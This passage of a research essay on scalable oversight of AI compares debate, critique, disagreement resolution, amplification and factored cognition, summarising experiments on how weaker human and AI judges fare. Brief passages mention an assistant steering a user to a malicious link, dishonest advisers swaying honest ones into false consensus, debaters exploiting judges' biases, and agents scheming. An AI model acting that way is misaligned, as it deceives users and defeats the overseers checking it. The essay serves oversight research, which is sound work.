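Experiments support the idea that people add most when they start out more accurate than the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes tests that used the same design, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) on different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They gained more on the hotel reviews but still did worse than the AI alone, whereas on the birds they beat it by 17 points.

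This comparison is between tasks, not between weaker and stronger people, but the wider evidence is similar. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, and when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

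The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, which would give strong overseers a lower *fw* for a given *fc*. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not measure it directly and found no significant difference between types of participant.

The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, so this shortfall has persisted with more capable AI.

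People improved more with AI assistance when the AI alone performed better than they did alone, as the formula would predict. Part of this may be regression to the mean, because the same unaided scores were used both to decide which partner was stronger and to calculate how much people gained. Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, which doesn't fit the view that the least expert people always gain most. But crowdworkers took part in different experiments, so differences in tasks or motivation might explain this.

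This is a good reason to defer to a reliable AI when the aim is to get the most answers right, but a weaker one in oversight. In the example with a 95% accurate AI, the expert and the novice are equally accurate, but the expert catches 48% of the AI's mistakes and the novice catches 14%. The expert is therefore the better overseer whenever missing a mistake does more harm than rejecting a right answer. The expert is better than simply copying the AI only if missing a mistake does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer.

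Deferring also requires knowing that the AI is reliable, and someone has to find that out without deferring. In the original example, the novice with help approves 96% of the AI's answers, but only 85% of the answers are right. A developer who used the approval rate to measure the AI's accuracy would overestimate it by 11 percentage points. The AI's confidence may not reveal this error, since it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones on the three sets of questions about deception that Xu and colleagues used.

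Deference is less of a problem when the advice comes from a different AI than the one under review. If a separate AI flags 60% of the wrong answers, an overseer who only follows it will catch 60% of them, which is more than the novice catches alone. This works only if the adviser does not share the blind spots of the AI it is checking. An overseer who hears two AIs argue for opposite answers cannot defer to both and needs some way to choose between them.

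## Debate and critique with weaker and stronger judges

In debate, two AIs look for mistakes in each other's case, which gives an overseer grounds for choosing between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it as a safety method in 2018. A lie should be easier to refute than to defend, because an AI defending a false answer has to keep its whole case consistent, while its opponent only has to find one flaw and show it to the judge. The judge must be able to recognize the flaw once it is pointed out, but doesn't have to be able to find it unaided.

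Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the example of a reviewer deciding whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule must meet 50 requirements about speakers and rooms and breaks one, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 10% chance of finding the conflict. If a critic names the broken requirement, one check is enough, provided the reviewer does it correctly. The paper's model has a single AI and no critic, and it allows for human mistakes. Zhang and colleagues show that a series of small checks can be reliable even when one large check would be too demanding for the same person.

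As with other advice, debate should therefore help judges of middling ability most, because they can recognise a flaw but would not have found it themselves. False objections may mislead judges who cannot recognise a flaw even when an AI points it out.

### Hidden evidence and weaker judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the early experiments that hid evidence from judges. AI debaters argued over two possible answers to questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Software marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine.

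| Judge | Alone | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both human and AI judges by 28 percentage points. It removed 70% of the humans' errors and 54% of the AI judges' errors, so the humans, who were the stronger judges, gained at least as much as the AI judges. This comparison is rough because the researchers kept only 21 of their 30 human recruits, choosing those who agreed with other judges and explained their verdicts well.

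When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was most often because the debater defending the right answer had made a weak case, usually by picking poor quotations. Debate helped mainly by showing judges relevant passages they had not read. An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so direct access to the evidence was better still. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their strong and weak parties differed only in access to information, so we can learn little from their results about a judge who has seen all the evidence and still cannot tell which side is right.

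Kenton and colleagues tested judges in that position by having one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, debate in front of four AI judges. The table shows results for text questions on subjects such as mathematics and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

| Judge | Strength as a judge | Debate compared with judging alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Middle | Better |
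| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Middle | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Strongest, same model as the debaters | Worse |

We would expect this pattern if debate mainly helps judges who can recognise flaws that they can't find themselves. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had no debater more capable than itself to learn from. But the judges between them in strength gained little or nothing. The researchers also suspect that AI judges do poorly at judging debates because developers train them to answer questions directly. If so, the results may understate how much debate could help a judge with some practice.

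Gemma 7B was also the only judge that debate did not help when the researchers hid the source text. A judge that is missing information still needs some ability to use what the debaters supply.

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, where judges tended to accept the AI's choice of answer whether it was right or wrong. Debate, which adds an opponent, made judges much better at rejecting wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Because the AI chose correctly on 84% of the text questions where the judge had all the information, these two effects roughly cancelled out for the strongest judge. Weaker judges were less accurate with debate than with open consultancy. An overseer who mainly wants to catch mistakes might still prefer debate, but it leads weaker judges to reject more right answers than stronger judges do.

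### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. One AI, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A second copy of the same model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. Neither has to defend a position it would reject. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, where the judge hears only from the proposer.

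The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. Software can check the answers to both. In the table, the number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Proposer's solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy |
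|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

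The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, because the judge did better with consultancy. The gains on the three successful pairings range from about 7 to 16 points.

A judge's own ability to solve the problems did not predict whether it gained. The judges with the highest and lowest solve rates both gained. The proposer's lead over the judge in solve rate did not explain the result either. It was 8.5 points in the first pairing and 8.7 points in the second, but only the first judge gained.

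Whether debate helped depended on how much better the critic was than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues compared the critic's macro-F1 with the judge's when the judge saw only the problem and the proposed solution. The critic scored clearly higher in the three pairings where debate helped. It scored slightly lower than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points higher in the smaller Qwen pairing.

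Solve rates can be a misleading guide to how much a critic will help. In the smaller Qwen pairing, Qwen3.5-35B solved many more problems than Qwen3-4B but was hardly better at judging someone else's solution, so it could give little help as a critic. Qwen3.5-35B did benefit from a critic when it was the judge in the larger Qwen pairing.

In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the critique scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. If this holds more generally, a good critic should bring different judges to about the same level, so those who start lowest should gain the most. Elasky and colleagues did not test this directly, because they never paired the same critic with two different judges.

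Judges would also match the critic's score if they copied its verdicts, so Elasky and colleagues checked the judges' written reasoning for signs that the judges had worked through the problem themselves. The table shows how often they had done so when they reached a correct verdict.

| Judge | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
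| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

The three judges that gained kept checking when a critic was present, while the other two checked less and tended to summarise the critic's arguments. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a critic that is better than the judge at classifying solutions and a judge that verifies the critic's claims.

The evidence that the critic must be better than the judge is stronger than the evidence that the judge must check carefully. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, and we would expect little gain from a critic no better than the judge, however carefully the judge checked. Pairing a careless judge with a much better critic would separate the two conditions.

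Checking the critic's verdict still matters because when critics erred, they mostly approved wrong solutions rather than inventing flaws. A judge who only repeats the verdict will miss all of those mistakes, and copying would be worse if the critic had a reason to mislead.

Debate helped mainly by leading judges to reject wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions that it rejected hardly changed. This trade-off is better than the one Kenton and colleagues found in open debate, where the opponent always had to object. A critic who is free to agree gives the judge fewer bad reasons to reject right solutions.

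A single critique provided almost all of the benefit. In the successful pairings, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges saw the full debate or only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening position. In earlier work, Kenton and colleagues likewise saw no significant change when they cut debates from three rounds to one, and Khan and colleagues' human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant worked less well than debate, so the benefit probably came from the critic's scrutiny and not just from more AI effort.

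The critic-judge gap is a promising hypothesis, but five pairings are too few to establish it as a rule. The judges with very low solve rates all worked on the logic puzzles, so the type of task might also explain some of the pattern. It is also unclear whether a critic would help as much with a research plan or an essay, where neither critic nor judge can settle an objection by running a program.

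### People and models with mistaken beliefs

A judge can also be weak because they start with a false belief. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tests whether debate corrects such beliefs or leads people to abandon true ones.

The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as mirror molecules and supersonic aircraft. For each, they wrote a true general statement and a false one, such as that humans have or have not built aircraft that can fly faster than sound. They then wrote ten pairs of more specific statements that fit the general ones. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into them and then decided they were not viable.

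Participants first chose between the general statements, which showed whether they started with a true or false belief about the topic. The researchers kept the two groups roughly equal in size, removing responses at random where necessary. Participants then chose between two specific statements, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

In the main test, the accuracy of 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Nineteen changed from a wrong answer to a right one, and four did the reverse. Another 80 people questioned a single AI consultant. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

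The gain of 16 points may be too high an estimate. The people in the main test started below the 50% they would have scored by guessing, and below the other groups in the study. Carro and colleagues also had two groups who read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Their gains were 11 and 4 points, neither of them statistically significant. Pooling all three groups gives an average gain of about 10 points:

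| General belief at the start | People | Before debate | After debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 143 | 28% | 44% | 16 points |
| True | 181 | 65% | 70% | 6 points |
| All | 324 | 48% | 59% | 10 points |

People who started with a false belief gained more in all three groups. Some of that gain could come from doubt instead of understanding, because a debate that only left everyone unsure would move people who began at 28% up towards 50%. But it would also move people who began at 65% down towards 50%, and they moved up, so debate must have given at least some people a better idea of which answer was right.

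But the people who gained most were still the worse judges. After the debate, those who had started with a false belief were right 44% of the time, which is worse than chance.

AI models don't already hold a suitable mix of true and false beliefs about these topics, so Carro and colleagues tested them in two ways. In the first, the models answered from what they already knew. The table shows the accuracy of six of the judges.

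| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma 3 4B's decline were statistically significant. Two other small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, also became less accurate.

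In the second test, the researchers wrote a true or false general belief into each model's instructions. This lowered the larger models' average starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.1% and GPT-4o to 60.9%, but barely changed the other three. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

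Carro and colleagues use "weaker" for models that are weaker than the debaters, but on these questions even Gemma 3 4B started with much higher accuracy than the human participants. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The human participants lacked many of the relevant facts, whereas the larger models had probably seen them in training. The small models seem to have known some of the facts, but the debaters easily persuaded them otherwise. We therefore can't tell from a judge's low accuracy whether debate will help, because the cause may be missing facts or an inability to weigh arguments.

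In an earlier experiment, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied a subject on which people have stronger views, COVID-19. Their paper, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, describes 34 participants with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each person judged whether several claims about COVID-19 were true, before and after either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a conversation with one GPT-4o consultant that argued for a randomly assigned answer.

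| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about 7 points from debate. Rahman and colleagues instead emphasise that debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. Those figures differ mostly because consultancy made mainstream judges worse, not because debate helped them more.

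The sceptics were also almost as accurate as the mainstream group before receiving any help. The experiment therefore compares people who differ in belief but not clearly in skill, and it does not contradict the larger gains that Carro and colleagues found among people with false beliefs.

Judges' confidence mattered more than which side they were on. Among judges who started with a wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence and 33.3% of those with high confidence. Low- and high-confidence judges abandoned right answers at similar rates (11.8% and 13.1%). Debate can therefore help a weak judge who is unsure more than an equally inaccurate judge who is confident. Carro and colleagues saw a smaller difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

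### Verdicts from several judges

Several weak judges might be more reliable after a debate than one. Carro and colleagues tested this by forming 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and taking each group's majority vote. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it.

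Majority voting makes this gain larger than the gain for individuals. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is above *p* when *p* is more than one half and below *p* when it is less. Debate raised the pooled participants' average accuracy from about 48.5%, just below one half, to 58.6%, so the formula predicts that majority accuracy would rise from about 48% to 63%.

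For the same reason, voting does little for judges whose accuracy remains below one half. Groups in which most people had started with a false general belief improved from 19.4% to 41.7% accuracy, while those in which most had started with a true one improved from 66.7% to 83.3%. The first kind of group gained slightly more, but its verdicts are still unreliable because its accuracy stayed below one half.

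Discussion did not improve human judges' accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in the groups that talked after reading a debate. Among AI judges, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels that mixed different models and personas from 58.3% to 64.3%. It slightly lowered the accuracy of panels made up of copies of one model, although that decline was not statistically significant. In these single-model panels, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. Forcing these panels to agree did more harm, lowering accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

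Increasing a panel from three to seven copies of the same judge did not significantly improve accuracy either, as we would expect when judges share their mistakes. An operator with several weak judges is therefore better off collecting separate votes from different kinds of judge than asking similar ones to reach a consensus.

### When the advisers can concede

Jiang and colleagues argue that debate is too hard for a weak judge, who has to choose between two sophisticated arguments and may understand neither. They propose an alternative called disagreement resolution, in which the AIs try to reach agreement before the judge decides.

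Two AI advisers first answer the question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this for up to five rounds, stopping if they agree. The judge reads the whole exchange and gives a verdict.

To see how this affects judges of different skill, suppose that exactly one adviser starts with the right answer. The exchange can end in a true consensus, a false consensus or continued disagreement. Jiang and colleagues assume that the judge almost always accepts a consensus and otherwise almost always picks one of the advisers' two answers. Leaving out the rare exceptions, the judge's accuracy is:

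accuracy = *T* + *U* × *q*

*T* is the share of questions that end in true consensus, *U* is the share that stay unresolved, and *q* is the chance that the judge picks the right side when the advisers disagree. In debate, the advisers cannot concede, so every question stays unresolved and accuracy is *q*.

Suppose 60% of exchanges end in true consensus, 15% in false consensus and 25% without agreement. For simplicity, suppose also that *q* is the same in both protocols.

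| Chance that the judge picks the right side | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% + 12.5% = 72.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% + 20% = 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% + 22.5% = 82.5% |

Accepting the consensus gains 22.5 points for a judge who can only guess, gains nothing for a judge who is right 80% of the time, and loses 7.5 points for the best judge. A consensus is right 80% of the time (60 out of 75), so accepting it helps only judges who are less reliable than that, as with deferring to a single AI.

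The weak judge gains here because the result depends less on the judge's skill, not because the judge has become better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The judges in the first two rows are 30 points apart under debate but 7.5 points apart with disagreement resolution, because their skill then affects only the quarter of questions that the advisers leave unresolved.

Jiang and colleagues prove three theorems about such protocols. First, a judge can be guaranteed to benefit from advisers only if at least one of them is more capable than the judge. Second, accuracy depends mainly on the advisers when they usually agree. Third, disagreement resolution does at least as well as debate for a sufficiently weak judge, provided the advisers are well calibrated, meaning that they are confident when they are right and doubtful when they are wrong.

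The calibration condition is demanding. The theorem guarantees a true consensus on at least a fraction 1 − 8β of questions, where β is the average squared difference between an adviser's confidence in the right answer and whether it ends up choosing that answer (1 if it does, 0 if not). In the experiments, Jiang and colleagues counted "high" confidence as 75%, so even an adviser that was always right and always highly confident would have a β of 0.25², or 0.0625. The guarantee would then cover only 50% of questions. The theorem explains why weak judges could benefit, but experiments are needed to show whether they do in practice.

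The experiments used difficult multiple-choice questions on which two leading models disagreed and one was right. Judges averaged 19.6% accuracy alone and 49.2% with debate. Choosing at random between the two models' answers would have scored 50%, so on average debate helped these judges narrow the options to two but didn't help them choose between those two.

The overall advantage of disagreement resolution over debate depended heavily on the advisers:

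| Advisers | Debate | Two independent opinions | Disagreement resolution | Always following the better adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% | 59.3% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 46.3% | 54.6% | 67.6% | 64.9% |

With the first pair, judges did better on average when they just read the advisers' independent arguments, and better still if they always followed Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o readily changed its answer, whether its first answer was right or wrong. With the second pair, discussion produced better answers than either adviser gave alone. An overseer would not usually know in advance which adviser was better, or whether the two would correct each other's mistakes.

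Both pairs reached agreement on at least 96% of questions in every set, and the judge accepted at least 99.5% of those agreements. The unresolved share was therefore far smaller than the 25% in the example, and the judge had almost no influence on the outcome.

Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge alongside the two weaker models they had used, and ranked all three by their unaided scores on each set of questions. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the lowest-ranked judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two higher ranks. This fits the formula, since a consensus that is right only a little more than half the time can help a judge who is close to guessing but will hold back a better one. The comparison used only GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, so we don't know whether stronger judges would still do better with debate if the advisers reached the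 right answer more often.

All of this assumes that the advisers are honestly trying to find the right answer. Jiang and colleagues state this assumption and argue that dishonest advisers would be a similar problem for debate, but the two protocols could fail differently. In a debate, an honest adviser has to keep objecting to a false answer, even if the other adviser is more persuasive. In disagreement resolution, the honest adviser may concede, and a judge who accepts nearly every consensus is then likely to accept the false one. If such persuasion moved 20% of questions from true to false consensus in the example above, the judge who guesses would score 52.5%, still slightly better than with debate. The judge who picks the right side 80% of the time would score 60%, 20 points worse than with debate.

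## Amplification: splitting a question into parts a weaker overseer can judge

A weak judge may be unable to follow a whole debate even if every step is simple. In amplification, the overseer works on one small question at a time, and AI assistants answer the parts.

### The training cycle

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out a training method they call iterated amplification. One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a public transport system. People's direct judgements of the designs may be poor, and it would take years to see which one worked better. The method repeats four steps:

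1. A person splits the question into smaller ones, such as how useful each design would be, what it would cost and what could go wrong.
2. Copies of an AI assistant answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines the answers into a verdict.
4. A model learns to produce the same verdict directly, and becomes the assistant for the next round.

The assistant starts out answering at random, so at first the person can only answer questions that are easy enough to answer alone. Once the assistant has learned those answers, the person can split slightly harder questions into easy ones for it to answer, and the assistant then learns the harder answers too. If this keeps working, the assistant's answers eventually approximate those of an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

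The method needs a person because there is no external measure of whether an answer is good. Evaluating the transport designs requires value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable, and the model has to learn these from how the person weighs the answers.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The model learned each problem with 6,000 to 24,000 example splits, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can split real questions usefully.

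### Where the person's skill comes in

Christiano's 2016 essay *Capability Amplification* gives a smaller example. An assistant can't answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, so a person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much of each dissolves in a litre of water. It answers 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

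The person has to split the question into parts whose answers settle it. Someone who asked how quickly each substance dissolves would get accurate answers that don't settle the original question. The person also has to notice if an answer is implausible, and then combine the answers correctly. Combining them is trivial here but difficult for the transport designs, where cost, usefulness and risk may favor different options.

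AI can take over some of this work. Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so the person has to supply fewer examples. They also suggest that a sophisticated assistant could propose the smaller questions. This would help overseers who are bad at splitting questions, as long as they could recognise a bad split. However, if the model learns from someone who always forgets to ask about maintenance costs, it will probably leave them out in every later round.

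### Small differences over many steps

In the toy problems, the person's stand-in and the assistants were slightly less accurate on each deeper layer of questions, because an answer was right only if several answers in the layer below were right. Over many steps, this can turn a small difference in skill into a large one.

Suppose a question splits into 100 steps that must all be right. An overseer who is right on 99% of steps answers the whole question correctly 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). One who is right on 98% does so 13% of the time. The two would be hard to tell apart in a short test of single steps, but the first answers the whole question correctly nearly three times as often.

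Voting can remove most of this difference. If a majority of five independent answers decides each step, a step goes wrong only when at least three answers are wrong. That happens about once in 100,000 steps if each answer is 99% likely to be right, and about once in 13,000 if each is 98% likely.

Voting does not correct mistakes that all five voters make, for example because none of them knows a legal term. The table shows the chance of getting all 100 steps right if some of each overseer's mistakes are shared in this way and the rest are independent.

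| How each step is decided | 99% accurate per step | 98% accurate per step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 36.6% | 13.3% | 23.3 points |
| Majority of five, no shared mistakes | 99.9% | 99.2% | 0.7 points |
| Majority of five, a tenth of mistakes shared | 90.4% | 81.4% | 9.0 points |
| Majority of five, half of mistakes shared | 60.6% | 36.6% | 24.0 points |

Voting still makes both overseers more reliable when half of their mistakes are shared, but the gap between them is as large as it was without voting. Adding more voters of the same kind would not close that gap.

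When mistakes are independent, a weaker overseer can make up for lower accuracy with a few extra votes. For a roughly 70% chance of getting a million steps right, an overseer with 99% accuracy needs seven votes per step, and one with 98% accuracy needs nine. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a research note, describes MAKER, an AI system that used voting to complete a million steps without an error on a task where software could verify the steps. The note argues that when language models do the checking, the main difficulty is getting checks that do not share mistakes.

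### Is there a threshold of competence?

Some researchers suspect that amplification could help overseers almost without limit, but only if they are competent enough to begin with. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell propose such a threshold for debate, which they describe as a modified version of amplification. A good enough judge can follow arguments they could not have come up with and correct their biases when someone points them out. With a weaker judge, the debaters would win by exploiting those biases, so debate would make the verdicts worse.

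Irving and Askell call this model "only intuition". The range between clear success and clear failure could be very wide, and the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many.

We can see how a threshold might arise from a simple model of amplification. Suppose every question splits into two parts that must both be right. The assistants make three independent attempts at each part, and the part is right if at least two attempts are. The person's own work, which is splitting and combining (or answering directly, for the simplest questions), goes right with probability *h*. If answers in one layer are right with probability *a*, the accuracy in the next layer up is:

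*h* × (3*a*² − 2*a*³)²

The table shows what happens as questions get more complex and need more layers of splitting.

| Accuracy of the person's own work (*h*) | 10 layers | 20 layers | 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 95% | 90% | 87% | 6% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 96%, voting corrects mistakes as fast as new layers add them, so accuracy settles at 94% however many layers there are. At 95%, mistakes build up slowly until there are too many for voting to correct, and accuracy collapses. The threshold in this model is about 95.3%. It would change with the number of parts or attempts, and there might be no safe level if the attempts shared mistakes. A test with only 20 layers could miss the threshold, because in this model the overseer at 95% still does well at that depth.

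More attempts can help with a threshold caused by unreliable work, but not with one caused by a lack of understanding. *Capability Amplification* defines an "obstruction" as a line that amplification cannot cross, meaning that no system below the line can become as good as any system above it.

Its example is a textbook on general relativity written by many copies of a person who has never encountered calculus, with each copy working for only one day. Perhaps no single copy has time to understand the theory, so the understanding has to be spread across all of them, but together they must still explain it correctly. Christiano thought this sounded like a hard problem.

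Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, is more pessimistic in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He doubts that a system of people with an IQ of 90 who each live for a day would ever invent the wheel. He argues that even if such a system produced advanced work, its members might be following steps they did not understand. They then couldn't tell whether the system as a whole was doing good or harm, however honest and careful each was.

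In replies on the same page, Christiano accepts that these are real difficulties. He expects that people would eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each had only a short time. He sees the disagreement as being about how far thinking can be split up, and thinks experiments on simple tasks could help settle it. In *Towards Formalizing Universality*, he writes that the prospects for scaling up amplification or debate seem to depend on whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning.

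### People who see only one step

Factored cognition splits intellectual work into small pieces for people or AIs who each see little of the whole. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge arguments this way. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations that counted against the claim.

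Each participant saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed. The experiment covered 49 claims, 24 of them true.

Participants, who had never read the reviews, did no better than chance when they saw only the main claim. When they saw the full argument, the best rule for combining their estimates rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but also 14 of the 24 true ones, for an accuracy of 69%. This result is probably too favourable because Ought chose the rule after seeing the data. Two other rules gave accuracies of 59% and 55%.

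Requiring every step to pass produces this pattern. Suppose a judge correctly judges 90% of valid steps and 90% of invalid ones, and an argument has five steps. The judge accepts a fully valid argument 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and one with a single invalid step 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.9⁴). Lengthening an argument mostly makes the judge reject more right answers. Long chains are therefore less of a problem for an overseer who mainly needs to catch mistakes than the 100-step example suggests, provided that each mistake shows up in at least one step.

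Judges accepted some false claims. One was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban. The supporting claims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. Judges missed this gap, and the opposing expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations from the review. Ought counted nine false claims that passed under one of the rules, and judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them.

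The results also depended on the people who built the arguments, whose mistakes contributed substantially to 8 of the 12 cases in which the same rule rejected a true claim. If an argument leaves out the best evidence, a judge can't make up for that by assessing each step well.

Participants often disagreed about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including those that the experts had written to be false. The best rule for combining estimates came close to giving the most sceptical judge a veto. Averaging would have let through more false claims, because it doesn't correct a mistake that most judges share. Ought did not compare stronger and weaker judges, so we don't know which gained more from seeing one step at a time.

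### Splits that lose the point

Splitting a question works best when correct answers to the parts combine into a correct answer to the whole. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists recursive summarisation, which Wu and colleagues developed in 2021, among the methods built on decomposition. A model summarises short passages of a book and then summarises the summaries, so a person can check any one step without reading the whole book. But a detail in the first chapter may matter only because of how the book ends, and a person checking only that chapter's summary can't know this. Ought found a similar problem in a film review, where the paragraph as a whole was favourable but no single sentence revealed much about the film's quality.

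More recent work shows that AI can also split a question badly. Xu and colleagues had an AI divide questions into subtasks, some of which went to people. One question was whether an assistant was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, in which it tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The AI produced ten subtasks about gardening, such as how to remove weeds and keep cats away. None of the subtasks was about the assistant's behaviour, so even perfect answers from people would not have exposed it.

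The AI made a different mistake with logic puzzles. It translated each character's statement into formal logic, which it could do with complete confidence, but left out the step of working out which statements could be true together. Xu and colleagues suggest giving the AI separate splitting instructions for each kind of question. That might fix these cases, but someone still has to recognise each kind, and a weak overseer may not notice when a split leaves out the hard part.

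Even a faithful split may leave parts that are as hard to judge as the original question. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* considers people who have to decide whether a new AI agent is safe. Part of that decision is judging how relevant an experiment on a different model is to whether the new agent is scheming, and experts could disagree about this too. The paper concludes that splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but that nobody knows how often this is true for research of this kind.

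When a question does not split well into parts, developers might divide the work by expertise instead. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, each specialist considers the whole question but only rules out answers within their own field. This does little for overseers who don't know any field well.

### When splitting narrows the gap

Whether amplification narrows the gap between overseers depends on who splits the question and how hard the parts are. Suppose a novice working alone answers a complex question correctly 55% of the time, and an expert 80%. The question has ten parts, all of which must be judged correctly, and a bad split always leads to a wrong answer. The novice judges 99.5% of the parts correctly when they are easy and 90% when they are hard, while the expert judges 99.8% and 97% correctly. If the overseers have to split the question themselves,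 the novice finds a good split 60% of the time and the expert 90%.

| | Novice | Expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the whole question alone | 55% | 80% | 25 points |
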